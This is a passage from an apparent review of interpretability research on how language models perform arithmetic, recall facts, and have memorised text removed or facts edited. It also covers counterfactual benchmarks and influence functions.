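The division of labour may go further in other models. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond to the digits in one position, such as the 7 and 1 in the units of both 157 + 431 and 767 + 211. In Llama 3 8B, about 60 per cent of the neurons in each layer they examined belonged to a circuit for units, tens or hundreds, with little overlap between the circuits.

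They then swapped one circuit at a time. If 347 + 231 = 578 receives the units circuit's activations from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer should change to 573. Swapping produced the expected answer in 51 per cent of cases for the units circuit, 33 per cent for tens and 68.5 per cent for hundreds. In the version with 70 billion parameters, the rates were 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent. When the swapped-in units activations came from a sum with a carry, the units digit usually changed but the tens digit did not go up by one. Carries must therefore come from elsewhere, as they do in Haiku's two paths.

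Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many of the heuristics are parts of these circuits. They found a neuron for even results in the units circuit and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit. They call this evidence preliminary because they inspected a limited number of neurons by eye.

In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), Yao Yan studied when the answer forms by training simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of each layer in Llama 3 8B. Probes could detect carries almost perfectly by layer 19, but the right answer became the model's top choice only between layers 23 and 31. Because probes can detect information that the model doesn't use, Yan altered the model's computation directly in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026). Copying the last token's activations from one sum to another never transferred the answer at layers up to 16, and always did from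 layer 17. Switching off attention from layer 18 onwards left accuracy at 99.9 per cent or more, but switching it off from layer 17 reduced accuracy to almost zero.

Yan could edit individual digits of a sum in the later layers. To change 423 to 453, for example, you subtract the direction for "the tens digit is 2" and add the direction for "the tens digit is 5". Directions learned from sums in the 300s failed on sums in the 400s, but worked after a suitable rotation. The code for the tens digit therefore depends on the hundreds digit, though in a regular way.

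Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether Llama 3 uses the same neurons for arithmetic written as digits, word problems and Python code. Llama 3 8B got 97 per cent of multiplications right in code, 75 per cent in digits and 65 per cent in words. The most important neurons overlapped across the three formats. For problems that the model solved in code or words but not in digits, they copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

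Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit and that the failed runs activate it wrongly. The repairs are weaker evidence for this than they look. They copy the activations of neurons in the layers where the answer forms, so they may simply supply the finished answer. Only 54 per cent of the shared addition neurons followed exactly the same kinds of heuristic in all three formats, and for the other operations the share was 20 to 25 per cent.

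### When heuristics amount to an algorithm

Narrow rules can combine to give exact answers. Suppose a model sorts the numbers from 0 to 99 into 20 groups of five and treats each number as the middle of its group. To add 36 and 59, it adds 37 and 57 and gets an estimate of 94. An estimate made this way is never off by more than 4, and numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so only one number close enough to the estimate has the right last digit, here 95. This idealised version of Haiku's two paths answers all 10,000 problems correctly with 500 entries, 400 for the rough sums and 100 for the combinations of last digits.

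Each entry looks like a heuristic, but together the entries form a correct procedure for two-digit addition that is far shorter than a table of answers. Extending the scheme to three-digit numbers takes 40,100 entries, whereas the school method uses the same small table of digit sums for numbers of any length.

Description length is therefore a better test of whether a model has learned an algorithm than the appearance of single neurons. A collection of heuristics can reasonably be called an algorithm if it covers every case in its range and its description stops growing as the range widens. The evidence from Haiku and GPT-J is consistent with a compact but somewhat error-prone procedure for adding small numbers. Separate circuits for each digit could extend to longer numbers, but only with a reliable way to carry, which Baeumel and colleagues did not find. None of these studies shows that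 a language model has learned addition in general.

### Facts as keys and values

The layers of neurons that do arithmetic also help to recall facts. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that one can read such a layer as a memory. If $x$ is the list of numbers for a token, the layer adds

$$y = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i,$$

where $k_i$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$, $v_i$ holds its output weights and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. The input weights act as a key. When $x$ matches the key, the neuron becomes active and adds its value, $v_i$, to the list. As Nikankin and colleagues recount, Geva's team found keys that respond to particular phrases or topics, with values that favour words likely to come next.

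The formula is true of any layer of this type, whatever it has learned, so it isn't evidence that the layer stores facts. A key can match a person's name or a condition such as "the result is between 150 and 180", and Nikankin and colleagues use the same formula for their arithmetic neurons. Telling a stored fact from a step in a calculation requires finding out what activates the neuron and what its output does.

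Ameisen and colleagues did this for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in a small 18-layer model, which gives "basketball" a probability of 65 per cent. The words "plays" and "sport" activate features that favour the names of sports in general, including football. The name "Michael Jordan" activates features about basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Suppressing either group of features affected the answer more than it affected the other group. The model therefore picks the answer that both groups support, much as Haiku picks the sum that fits both a rough size and a last digit.

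Some of the features for Jordan also respond to other celebrities, and one is more active on the word "synergy" than on the name. So even a simple fact may not be stored in a single neuron or feature.

### From Dallas to Austin

Some questions require two facts. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features and features for naming a capital then lead to "Austin". This suggests that Haiku finds the state and then its capital, rather than recalling one memorised association.

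Swapping activations gives the best evidence for the intermediate step. The researchers replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model's answer changed to Sacramento. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model no longer answered with a capital.

This method combines two stored facts with a procedure for joining them, which also works for other states. Going through the state also saves space. To answer ten questions about the state of each of 1,000 cities, a model could store 10,000 separate answers. If it goes through the state, it needs 1,000 links from cities to states and 500 from the 50 states to the answers. The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku uses both methods side by side.

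The intermediate step can also be something the text never mentions. Given a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, Haiku suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition, were active although the word did not appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which would fit a gall bladder problem.

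### A direction for reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a general difference between questions that need reasoning and questions that need recall. They averaged a model's activations at the last token of many reasoning questions and subtracted the average for recall questions:

$$r = \bar h_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar h_{\text{recall}}.$$

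This gives one direction, $r$, in the space of activations. Another model, GPT-4o, rated how much reasoning each question in a set of exam questions needs. In Llama 3 8B, the questions' positions along $r$ had a rank correlation of 0.84 with these ratings. Programming tasks, which need both reasoning and recall, fell near the middle.

The direction also affects the answers. Hong and colleagues pushed activations towards reasoning on reasoning questions and towards recall on recall questions, after tuning the strength of the push. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 24.2 to 33.5 per cent on the exam questions rated as reasoning, and from 41.1 to 48.3 per cent on those rated as recall. Across four models and six sets of questions, the gains ranged from zero to 15.5 points.

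In one example, the model was asked how fast a sound travels if its frequency is four times as high. It reasoned that the sound would travel at a quarter of the speed. When it was pushed towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed stays the same.

This does not show that a model has separate parts for reasoning and recall, because the direction could signal the kind of question while many of the same neurons process both kinds. The questions about Dallas and Michael Jordan also suggest that recall often involves several steps. Hong and colleagues define memorisation by behaviour, as poor performance on altered versions of familiar problems, rather than by what the weights store.

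### How much of a model researchers can explain

The percentages in these studies measure very different things:

| Study | What the researchers used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | A circuit for each operation in Llama 3 8B | $F$ of 0.96 on problems the model gets right |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | 1% of GPT-J's neurons | 80% of additions right |
| Baeumel and colleagues | The units circuit in Llama 3 8B | 51% of swaps gave the intended answer |
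| Ameisen and colleagues | A replacement for an 18-layer model's neurons | Same next token in 50% of cases |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku | Satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts |

None of them measures how much of a whole model researchers understand. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, and that they chose the examples because the method worked. Attribution graphs also treat attention as fixed, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. The correction for whatever the features miss is uninterpreted.

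Researchers also tend to choose tasks that are easy to study. Arithmetic problems have known answers and a small set of inputs, so researchers can plot a feature's activity on all 10,000 two-digit sums, which they can't do for legal arguments. Nikankin and colleagues add that people look for patterns they already recognise, so a neuron that doesn't fit a human category may go unexplained.

Anthropic's interpretability team writes of large language models on its site, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who reverse-engineered the modular addition network, describes his team's move to "a more pragmatic vision" of interpretability research, built around testable tasks that address safety problems in today's models.

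## Removing or adding facts by changing the weights

If a model stored its facts in one part of its weights and its procedures in another, researchers could delete the facts and leave the procedures working. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried something close to this on OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters and public training text. They split the weights by curvature and deleted the directions in which the loss rises most slowly, rather than searching for the neurons behind particular passages.

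### Splitting a matrix by curvature

Nobody can measure the curvature of a large model exactly, because the full table has an entry for every pair of weights. A single matrix that turns 4,000 numbers into 11,000 has 44 million weights, so its table would have about 1.9 quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two much smaller tables:

1. They run about 20 million tokens of text through the model and record the activations $a$ that enter each matrix.
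2. They also record the gradient $g$ at the matrix's output, which is how much the loss would change if each output number changed slightly.
3. They average the products of these numbers to get $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$. For the matrix above, the two tables have 137 million entries between them.
4. They split $A$ into perpendicular input directions $v_j$ and $G$ into perpendicular output directions $u_i$. Each pair of an input and an output direction is one direction in parameter space. Its estimated curvature is $\lambda_i\mu_j$, where $\mu_j$ measures how strongly activations vary along $v_j$ and $\lambda_i$ how strongly gradients vary along $u_i$.
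5. They write the matrix as a sum over these pairs,

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j,$$

keep the pairs with the highest curvature until these make up 60 per cent of the total, and set the other coefficients to zero.

The edit changed two matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 layers. In the test, the model was given 64 tokens from a passage it had memorised and had to produce the next 48 exactly. It did so for 99.9 per cent of the passages before the edit and 3.4 per cent afterwards. On famous quotations, which weren't used to tune the method, recitation fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. A rival method, which learns from examples of memorised text which weights to remove, cut recitation to 6.0 per cent on the passages but only to 60 per cent on the quotations. The edit also made the model slightly worse at ordinary text, adding about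 0.26 bits of loss per token.

An experiment with images gives the clearest sign that memorised and general knowledge can be separated. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with random labels on a tenth of its photographs. Before they edited its weights, the classifier gave 81.6 per cent of these photographs their random label and 10.5 per cent their true one. Afterwards, it gave 3.5 per cent their random label and 66.5 per cent their true one, and its accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The network had evidently learned enough to recognise most of the mislabelled photographs, but the memorised labels had been overriding that knowledge.

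The method may work without curvature. Merullo and colleagues also tried singular value decomposition, which needs no data and ranks a matrix's directions by how much each contributes to the matrix. It did about as well in the 7-billion-parameter model, with 3.0 per cent on the passages and 17.5 per cent on the quotations, but it did worse on quotations in a smaller model. The researchers don't claim that either edit erases the text permanently, because further training may bring it back.

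### Steep for one example, flat on average

Deleting flat directions can remove memorisation, even though earlier studies linked memorisation to high curvature. Those studies looked at one example at a time, and the loss on an exactly memorised passage jumps when the weights involved change slightly. K-FAC averages curvature over many examples, so a direction that is sharp for one passage can be nearly flat on average.

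Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, and each depends on its own direction in parameter space. Along that direction, the loss on that passage has a curvature of 100 and the loss on the other 999 has none. All 1,000 passages also depend on a shared direction, perhaps for grammar, along which the loss on each has a curvature of 1. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature is 100/1,000 = 0.1 along each passage's own direction and 1 along the shared one, so the shared direction has ten times the average curvature even though it has only a hundredth of the curvature for any single passage.

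Averaging dilutes the private directions. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions largely cancel out, but K-FAC has no negative curvature to cancel the positive. The dilution affects anything that few inputs use, so the edit can remove rare facts and rarely needed procedures as well as memorised passages. The results for facts fit this. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies, one of the rarest kinds of fact tested, fell by 78 per cent, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed.

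### Why did arithmetic suffer?

The edit affected some abilities much more than others:

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy on true-or-false expressions such as "not (True) and False" rose from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent. But accuracy at counting the objects in a list, which could also be called reasoning, fell from 62.4 to 39.6 per cent. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

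One explanation is that the model had memorised its sums. Another is that it adds with many narrow heuristics, each used on few inputs. Merullo and colleagues point out that the deleted directions could also have held a precise general procedure, like the helix found in GPT-J. The edit can't distinguish these explanations. Most text contains no sums, so even an exact algorithm for addition would be active on few tokens and have low average curvature.

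Arithmetic also requires precision, because slightly distorting a helix like GPT-J's could produce a wrong number. If OLMo-2 completes sums in layers as late as Llama 3 8B does, the edit also changed those layers. The answer 220 has only its tens digit wrong, which looks more like a damaged calculation than a missing memory, though this is a single example.

### Memorised stories share neurons with language

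In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found that memorised stories were harder to remove cleanly than memorised strings of random tokens. They trained small language models on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times each. In a second set-up, the repeated stories ended in strings of random tokens. They used two standard methods to find the neurons responsible for the repeated text, then switched those neurons off. One method removed the random strings with little harm to the model, but it struggled to remove the natural stories and did more damage when it removed them.

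A likely reason is that the model can store a natural story partly with features it already uses for other stories, whereas a random string has little in common with anything else. In a simplified linear model, Ghosal and colleagues prove that gradient descent doesn't reach the solution that keeps memorised and general features separate. It tends to find solutions with small weights, and reusing existing features takes smaller weights than building new ones.

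Ghosal and colleagues then tried to force a separation by letting repeated stories change only one set of neurons, the memory neurons, and letting all other text change only the rest. The model learned language less well, and deleting the memory neurons still harmed it. The harm grew as training went on, because the memory neurons had been active during training and the other neurons had learned to work alongside them. They also prove for a simple case that deleting a memory neuron doesn't produce the same model as never training on the memorised example.

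Their solution, memorisation sinks, trains 70 per cent of the neurons in each layer on every text. The remaining 30 per cent form a pool, and each text activates its own fixed selection from it. In the shared neurons, training on other texts keeps overwriting the details specific to any one text. A text's pool neurons are inactive for most other texts, so its details can build up there. After training, the researchers delete the whole pool.

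In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, this method closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The models remained about as good at new stories as normally trained ones, so they had still learned from the repetition. But the method needs a label that identifies every copy of a text. It still worked when 10 per cent of these labels were wrong, but much less well when half were. The researchers haven't tested whether a determined attacker could still extract the stories.

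A later study seems to contradict the finding that memorised text is hard to remove. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) calculated which weights did most to lower the loss on memorised passages in the Pythia models. These weights were spread over many layers but were most concentrated in the lower ones. Yet in a model with a billion parameters, setting at most 0.002 per cent of the weights to zero stopped all the tested recitations and changed the loss on other text by less than 0.1. In models of up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough to stop the recitations.

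The two results are compatible if recitation needs a shared mechanism as well as stored text. For example, an attention head might carry information about the preceding words to the layers that supply the continuation. Disabling that head would stop the recitation without removing the stored text. A successful deletion therefore shows that the deleted part was necessary for some behaviour, but not that it contained the information.

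### Changing a single fact

Adding a fact raises a similar problem. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, describe the usual way to edit one. Suppose the model should say that Alex works for Lab N instead of Lab M. The editor picks a layer and looks at its neurons' activations $k$ at the last token of Alex's name. The layer's output weights $W$ turn these into the output $Wk$. With the weights fixed, gradient descent finds a different output, $v^\star$, that would make the model answer "Lab N". The editor then changes $W$ so that the layer produces $v^\star$. The simplest change that does this is

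$$\Delta W = \frac{(v^\star - Wk)\,k^\top}{\lVert k\rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $k$ gives $v^\star - Wk$, the missing amount. For a different input $k'$, the output shifts by that amount times $k\cdot k'/\lVert k\rVert^2$. An input orthogonal to $k$ is unaffected, but the model may partly associate a similar name with Alex's new job.

This formula works in any layer whose output can change the answer, even one that had nothing to do with the old fact. A successful edit shows that the layer can override the old answer, which may still be stored elsewhere. There is evidence that it often is. Ali Holmov and colleagues reversed more than 70 per cent of the edits made by two well-known methods by masking less than 10 per cent of the edited weights (recounted in O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026, *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*).

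### Twenty facts in a row

O'Neill and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on twenty invented facts, one after another. One such fact was "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." One version of the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers and consequences of the fact.

Repetition taught the models to state a fact but not to use it. For example, a model might say when Zorvathine melts without working out that a Zorvathine container couldn't hold liquid nitrogen. Answers that merely contained the fact were 26 to 28 percentage points more common than answers that fully addressed the question. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

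After all twenty facts, the model trained by repetition answered 1 per cent of the questions about the first nineteen correctly, compared with 46 per cent for the model trained on varied examples. To find out why, the researchers taught a model one fact and then ten others, and varied the training for each part separately:

| | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| **First fact repeated** | 9.0% | 47.8% |
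| **First fact varied** | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model could still use the first fact depended on how it learned the later ones. How it learned the first fact made no clear difference. Repetition changed the weights more, and the researchers didn't control for the size of the updates, so larger updates may explain part of the effect.

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether facts survive better when each has its own directions in the weights. They added a penalty that pushed each update away from the directions used by earlier ones. This reduced the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Accuracy on questions that required using earlier facts was 46.7 per cent with the penalty and 44.4 per cent without it, a difference too small to show a benefit. The updates hardly overlapped even without the penalty, so shared directions probably weren't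 the main cause of forgetting.

Many of the forgotten facts had also left traces in the model. The researchers measured the log-probability that the model assigned to a sentence stating each fact. In 54 cases, a model trained by repetition failed every question about an earlier fact but kept a median of 69 per cent of the original gain in log-probability. About 69 per cent of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a later fact. Newer facts often seem to have interfered with the model's answers about older facts that it hadn't fully lost.

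This evidence is indirect. The gain is measured against the original model, so some of it might come from training on many sentences in a similar style. O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that anyone could recover the forgotten answers. The model also became worse in general. Even with varied examples, its average score on an unrelated set of questions fell from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent.

### A separate table for facts

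Some designers give facts their own place from the start. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe Engram, a lookup table from the Chinese company DeepSeek that trains together with the rest of the model. At each token, a fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into row numbers, and the model fetches those rows. The phrase "Alexander the Great" therefore always leads to the same rows. The model computes a key $k$ and a value $v$ from them and compares the key with its current activations $h$:

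$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar h\cdot \bar k}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \alpha v.$$

The bars mean that both lists are rescaled to a standard size, $d$ is the number of entries in each list, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. This gate can shrink a row's contribution to nearly zero when the row doesn't suit the context.

Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, trained on the same 262 billion tokens. In one of them, they moved 5.7 billion parameters from the ordinary layers to a table:

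| Test | Without a table | With a table |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

Surprisingly, the table helped more with reasoning tasks than with plain factual recall. Cheng and colleagues think this is because it replaces some of the processing in the early layers. An ordinary model can take about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one particular person, and a table can supply this at once. The activations in layer 5 of the model with a table most resembled those in about layer 12 of the ordinary model, which leaves more layers for reasoning. Results were best when the table had 20 to 25 per cent of the parameters that are inactive at any one token, and worse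 when it was too large.

When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off, scores on factual tests fell to between 29 and 44 per cent of their former level, while reading comprehension kept 81 to 93 per cent. They conclude that the table is the main store of facts. But TriviaQA fell to 29 per cent, even though a model trained without a table did almost as well on it as the intact model. The ordinary layers can evidently learn most of these facts, but when there is a table, the table stores them instead. Switching it off therefore measures how much the trained model relies on the table, and the researchers caution that this model was never trained with the table off.

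Released models now use such tables. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 196 billion parameters in its tables and 552 billion in the rest of the model, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). When Chen, Li and colleagues set all the table rows to zero in *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the model's score fell from 52.4 to 15.6 per cent on PopQA, but only from 82.8 to 68.4 per cent on TriviaQA, so the rest of the model could still answer most of the questions about better-known facts. The same change to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a smaller table, lowered its PopQA score by 12.9 points and its TriviaQA score by 9.7.

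The gates show a similar pattern. For the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the pieces of "Pianoplayers". When the table was stored at about one bit per number, the model answered Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess. This kind of compression lowered the score by 6.2 points on the quarter of PopQA questions about the least popular subjects and by 1.5 points on the quarter about the most popular.

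A model may also make little use of its table. *Think Twice* (2026) reports on two models with tables of this type, the larger with 1.8 billion parameters. After training, their average gates were at most 0.0141, and removing the tables barely hurt performance. A likely reason is that the layers before the table already combined neighbouring tokens.

Facts are easier to edit when a model does use its table, because changing a row affects the model only when a text looks up that row (*User as Engram*, 2026). But rows belong to phrases, so "works for Alex" and "the employer of Alex" may lead to different rows. Cai and colleagues therefore generate several wordings of each fact and calculate one set of row changes that works for all of them, with a penalty for changing rows that many other texts use.

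On a standard set of false facts, 99.5 per cent of edits to the table succeeded, and 97.0 per cent also worked with new wordings. For the best method that edits ordinary weights, the figures were 99.1 and 67.1 per cent. Accuracy on related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 86.8 to 85.2 per cent after editing the table, and to 63.5 per cent with the other method. A table can therefore control specific answers with few side effects, but the old answers could still be present in the other layers.

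## Tests on new problems and tracing answers to training text

Editing a model or examining its internals requires its weights, which companies keep private for most leading models. But anyone can ask these models questions, and much of the debate about memorisation depends on which questions models answer correctly.

### What right and wrong answers can show

A right answer is good evidence of a learned pattern only if the model can't have stored it. When a small network trains on 30 per cent of the modulo-113 table and then correctly fills in the other 8,938 cells, it must have found some pattern, because guessing would get only about 79 right. We can't tell from the answers which pattern it found, because the Clock and Pizza algorithms give the same ones. Wrong answers are harder to interpret, because a model can have a sound procedure and still make a mistake in using it or misread the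 question.

It is hard to know which questions are new to a language model because of contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can reasonably keep trillions of training tokens separate from the standard tests any more. Even rephrased questions in the training data can raise a model's score, and a search for matching words won't find them. Removing exact copies doesn't solve the problem either, because *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models pieced memories together from passages that only partly overlapped.

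### Addition in base 9

One solution is to change the rules of a familiar task. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and the second column counts nines instead of tens. To add 36 and 47, you add 6 and 7 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four units, so you write 4 and carry 1. The answer is 84, rather than 83 as in base 10.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave this and ten other altered tasks to GPT-4 and three other models of the time. They used 1,000 two-digit sums in each base. To check that a model understood the base, they also asked it which number comes next. After 38 in base 9, for example, comes 40. GPT-4 scored as follows:

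| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Sums, when told to think step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Next number | 98% | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Its skill therefore seems to have depended on how many examples of each base were in its training text. Giving it up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap with base 10 but didn't close it in bases 9, 11 and 16. The models also judged logical arguments more accurately when the premises were true in the real world, although that doesn't affect whether a conclusion follows.

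These results show that GPT-4 had no general procedure for addition that it could reliably apply in any base, but not that it had memorised its base-10 sums. A network that has learned addition modulo 113 perfectly would fail at addition modulo 112, because the waves in its weights fit only 113. GPT-J's helix, with its periods of 10 and 100, is equally specific to decimal numbers. So a test with altered rules measures how flexible a procedure is, and an exact but inflexible algorithm would fail it.

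Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. Models that did better on the ordinary tasks usually did better on the altered ones too, so part of the skill carried over. Wu and colleagues also concede that base 9 may be slightly harder than base 10, because its sums have more digits on average.

An altered task can also require an extra skill. When researchers changed the order of the alphabet in a test of analogies between strings of letters, language models did worse. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) attributes the drop to the models' known weakness at counting, which the altered problems require, rather than to an inability to reason by analogy.

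The newer tests in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) include sums in the same five bases. GPT-4's scores come from a March 2023 model and may not describe current ones. A model that can run Python also doesn't need a base-9 procedure in its weights, because one line of code gives the exact answer.

### New names and numbers

A milder change keeps the rules of a problem and replaces the details. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues did this with GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school word problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 variants of each, which they called GSM-Symbolic. The 25 models they tested did worse on the variants than on the originals, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

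Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models. The 50 variants of a problem aren't independent pieces of evidence, since a model that finds one of them hard will probably find the others hard too. They therefore modelled the chance $p$ of a right answer as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + u_i,$$

where $V$ is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and $u_i$ is how easy template $i$ is for that model. If new names and numbers make problems harder, $\beta_1$ is negative. They fitted the formula 2,000 times for each model, each time drawing a new random sample of templates, to see how far $\beta_1$ varied by chance.

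The change was statistically significant in only 8 of the 20 models, but that is far more than the one that chance alone would produce at the usual threshold. The other 12 may also have become slightly worse without the test detecting it, because there were only 100 original problems. At 80 per cent accuracy, the standard error for 100 problems is 4 percentage points.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although the original study had found no significant increase in the range of the numbers. When they added a measure of the numbers' size to the formula, the effect of the new wording was no longer significant in four of the eight models, so some of the lost accuracy came from harder arithmetic.

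The eight models didn't all fail for the same reason. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, no longer did worse on the variants when it wrote a Python program to do the calculation, which suggests that its arithmetic was weak. Google's Gemma-2b no longer did worse when the worked examples in its prompt listed the given quantities before solving the problem, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to. For just two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers could find no explanation except that the models were repeating patterns from their training data.

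All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent. The re-analysis also left out the harder versions of GSM-Symbolic, some of which add irrelevant statements to the problems. The re-analysis weakens the case that language models in general answer school mathematics problems from memory, but it can't show how well today's leading models would do.

### Facts asked in reverse

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models which had learned a fact in one direction usually couldn't give it in the other, and called this the reversal curse. For example, a model that had learned from its training text that Daphne Barrington directed the film *A Journey Through Time* usually couldn't name her when asked who directed the film.

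The answer to the reversed question has to follow from the original fact. "Every penguin is a bird" doesn't imply that every bird is a penguin. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test using a relation and its inverse, such as "directed" and "was directed by".

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) demonstrated the failure in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* with 1,000 invented entities and 20 invented relations, which gave 20,000 facts. They trained a small model on 19,800 of these facts in both directions and on the other 200 in only one. The model had plenty of examples to learn from that every relation has an inverse, and using this rule, it would need to store each fact only once. But after ordinary training, it answered almost none of the 200 reversed questions correctly.

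The usual way of training explains this. When the text gives the director's name before the film, training makes the film more probable after the name but doesn't make the name more probable after the film. If a layer works as a memory of keys and values, it gains a key that matches Barrington and a value that makes the film more probable, but no key that matches the film.

The researchers then placed a copy of each training sentence, with some words hidden, before the original, so that the model sometimes had to predict the director from the film. Accuracy on reversed questions rose to 99.5 per cent for the invented entities. In Gemma 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters that had already trained on ordinary text, accuracy reached 45 per cent for invented celebrities. When the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for, accuracy fell to zero.

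Even the successful models seem to have stored each fact twice, once in each direction. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and in the models trained with hidden words, a simple classifier couldn't distinguish such a pair from two unrelated facts. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so the two directions may still be linked in a more complicated way.

The reversal curse isn't a fixed limit of autoregressive models. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on reversed facts from near zero to 50 per cent by changing only its fine-tuning data. They also proved that even a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts in this way. Models use facts in the prompt much more flexibly than facts in their weights. The curse is good evidence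 that ordinary training stores new facts as one-way associations, even when a short rule would save half the space.

### Tracing answers to documents

Ruis and colleagues looked for the training documents behind a model's answers. The direct method is to remove a document, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes less probable. This is far too expensive to do for millions of documents, so they estimated the effect with an influence function:

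$$I(x) = -\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x).$$

Here $L(x)$ is the loss on document $x$, $f$ is the log-probability of the model's answer, $\nabla$ is the slopes with respect to all the weights, and $H$ is the table of curvatures. In a model with one weight, giving a document slightly more emphasis moves the weight against the slope of that document's loss, and further where the curvature is low. Multiplying this movement by the slope of $f$ gives the change in the answer's log-probability. They estimated the curvature with a refinement of K-FAC, the approximation Merullo and colleagues used for their edits.

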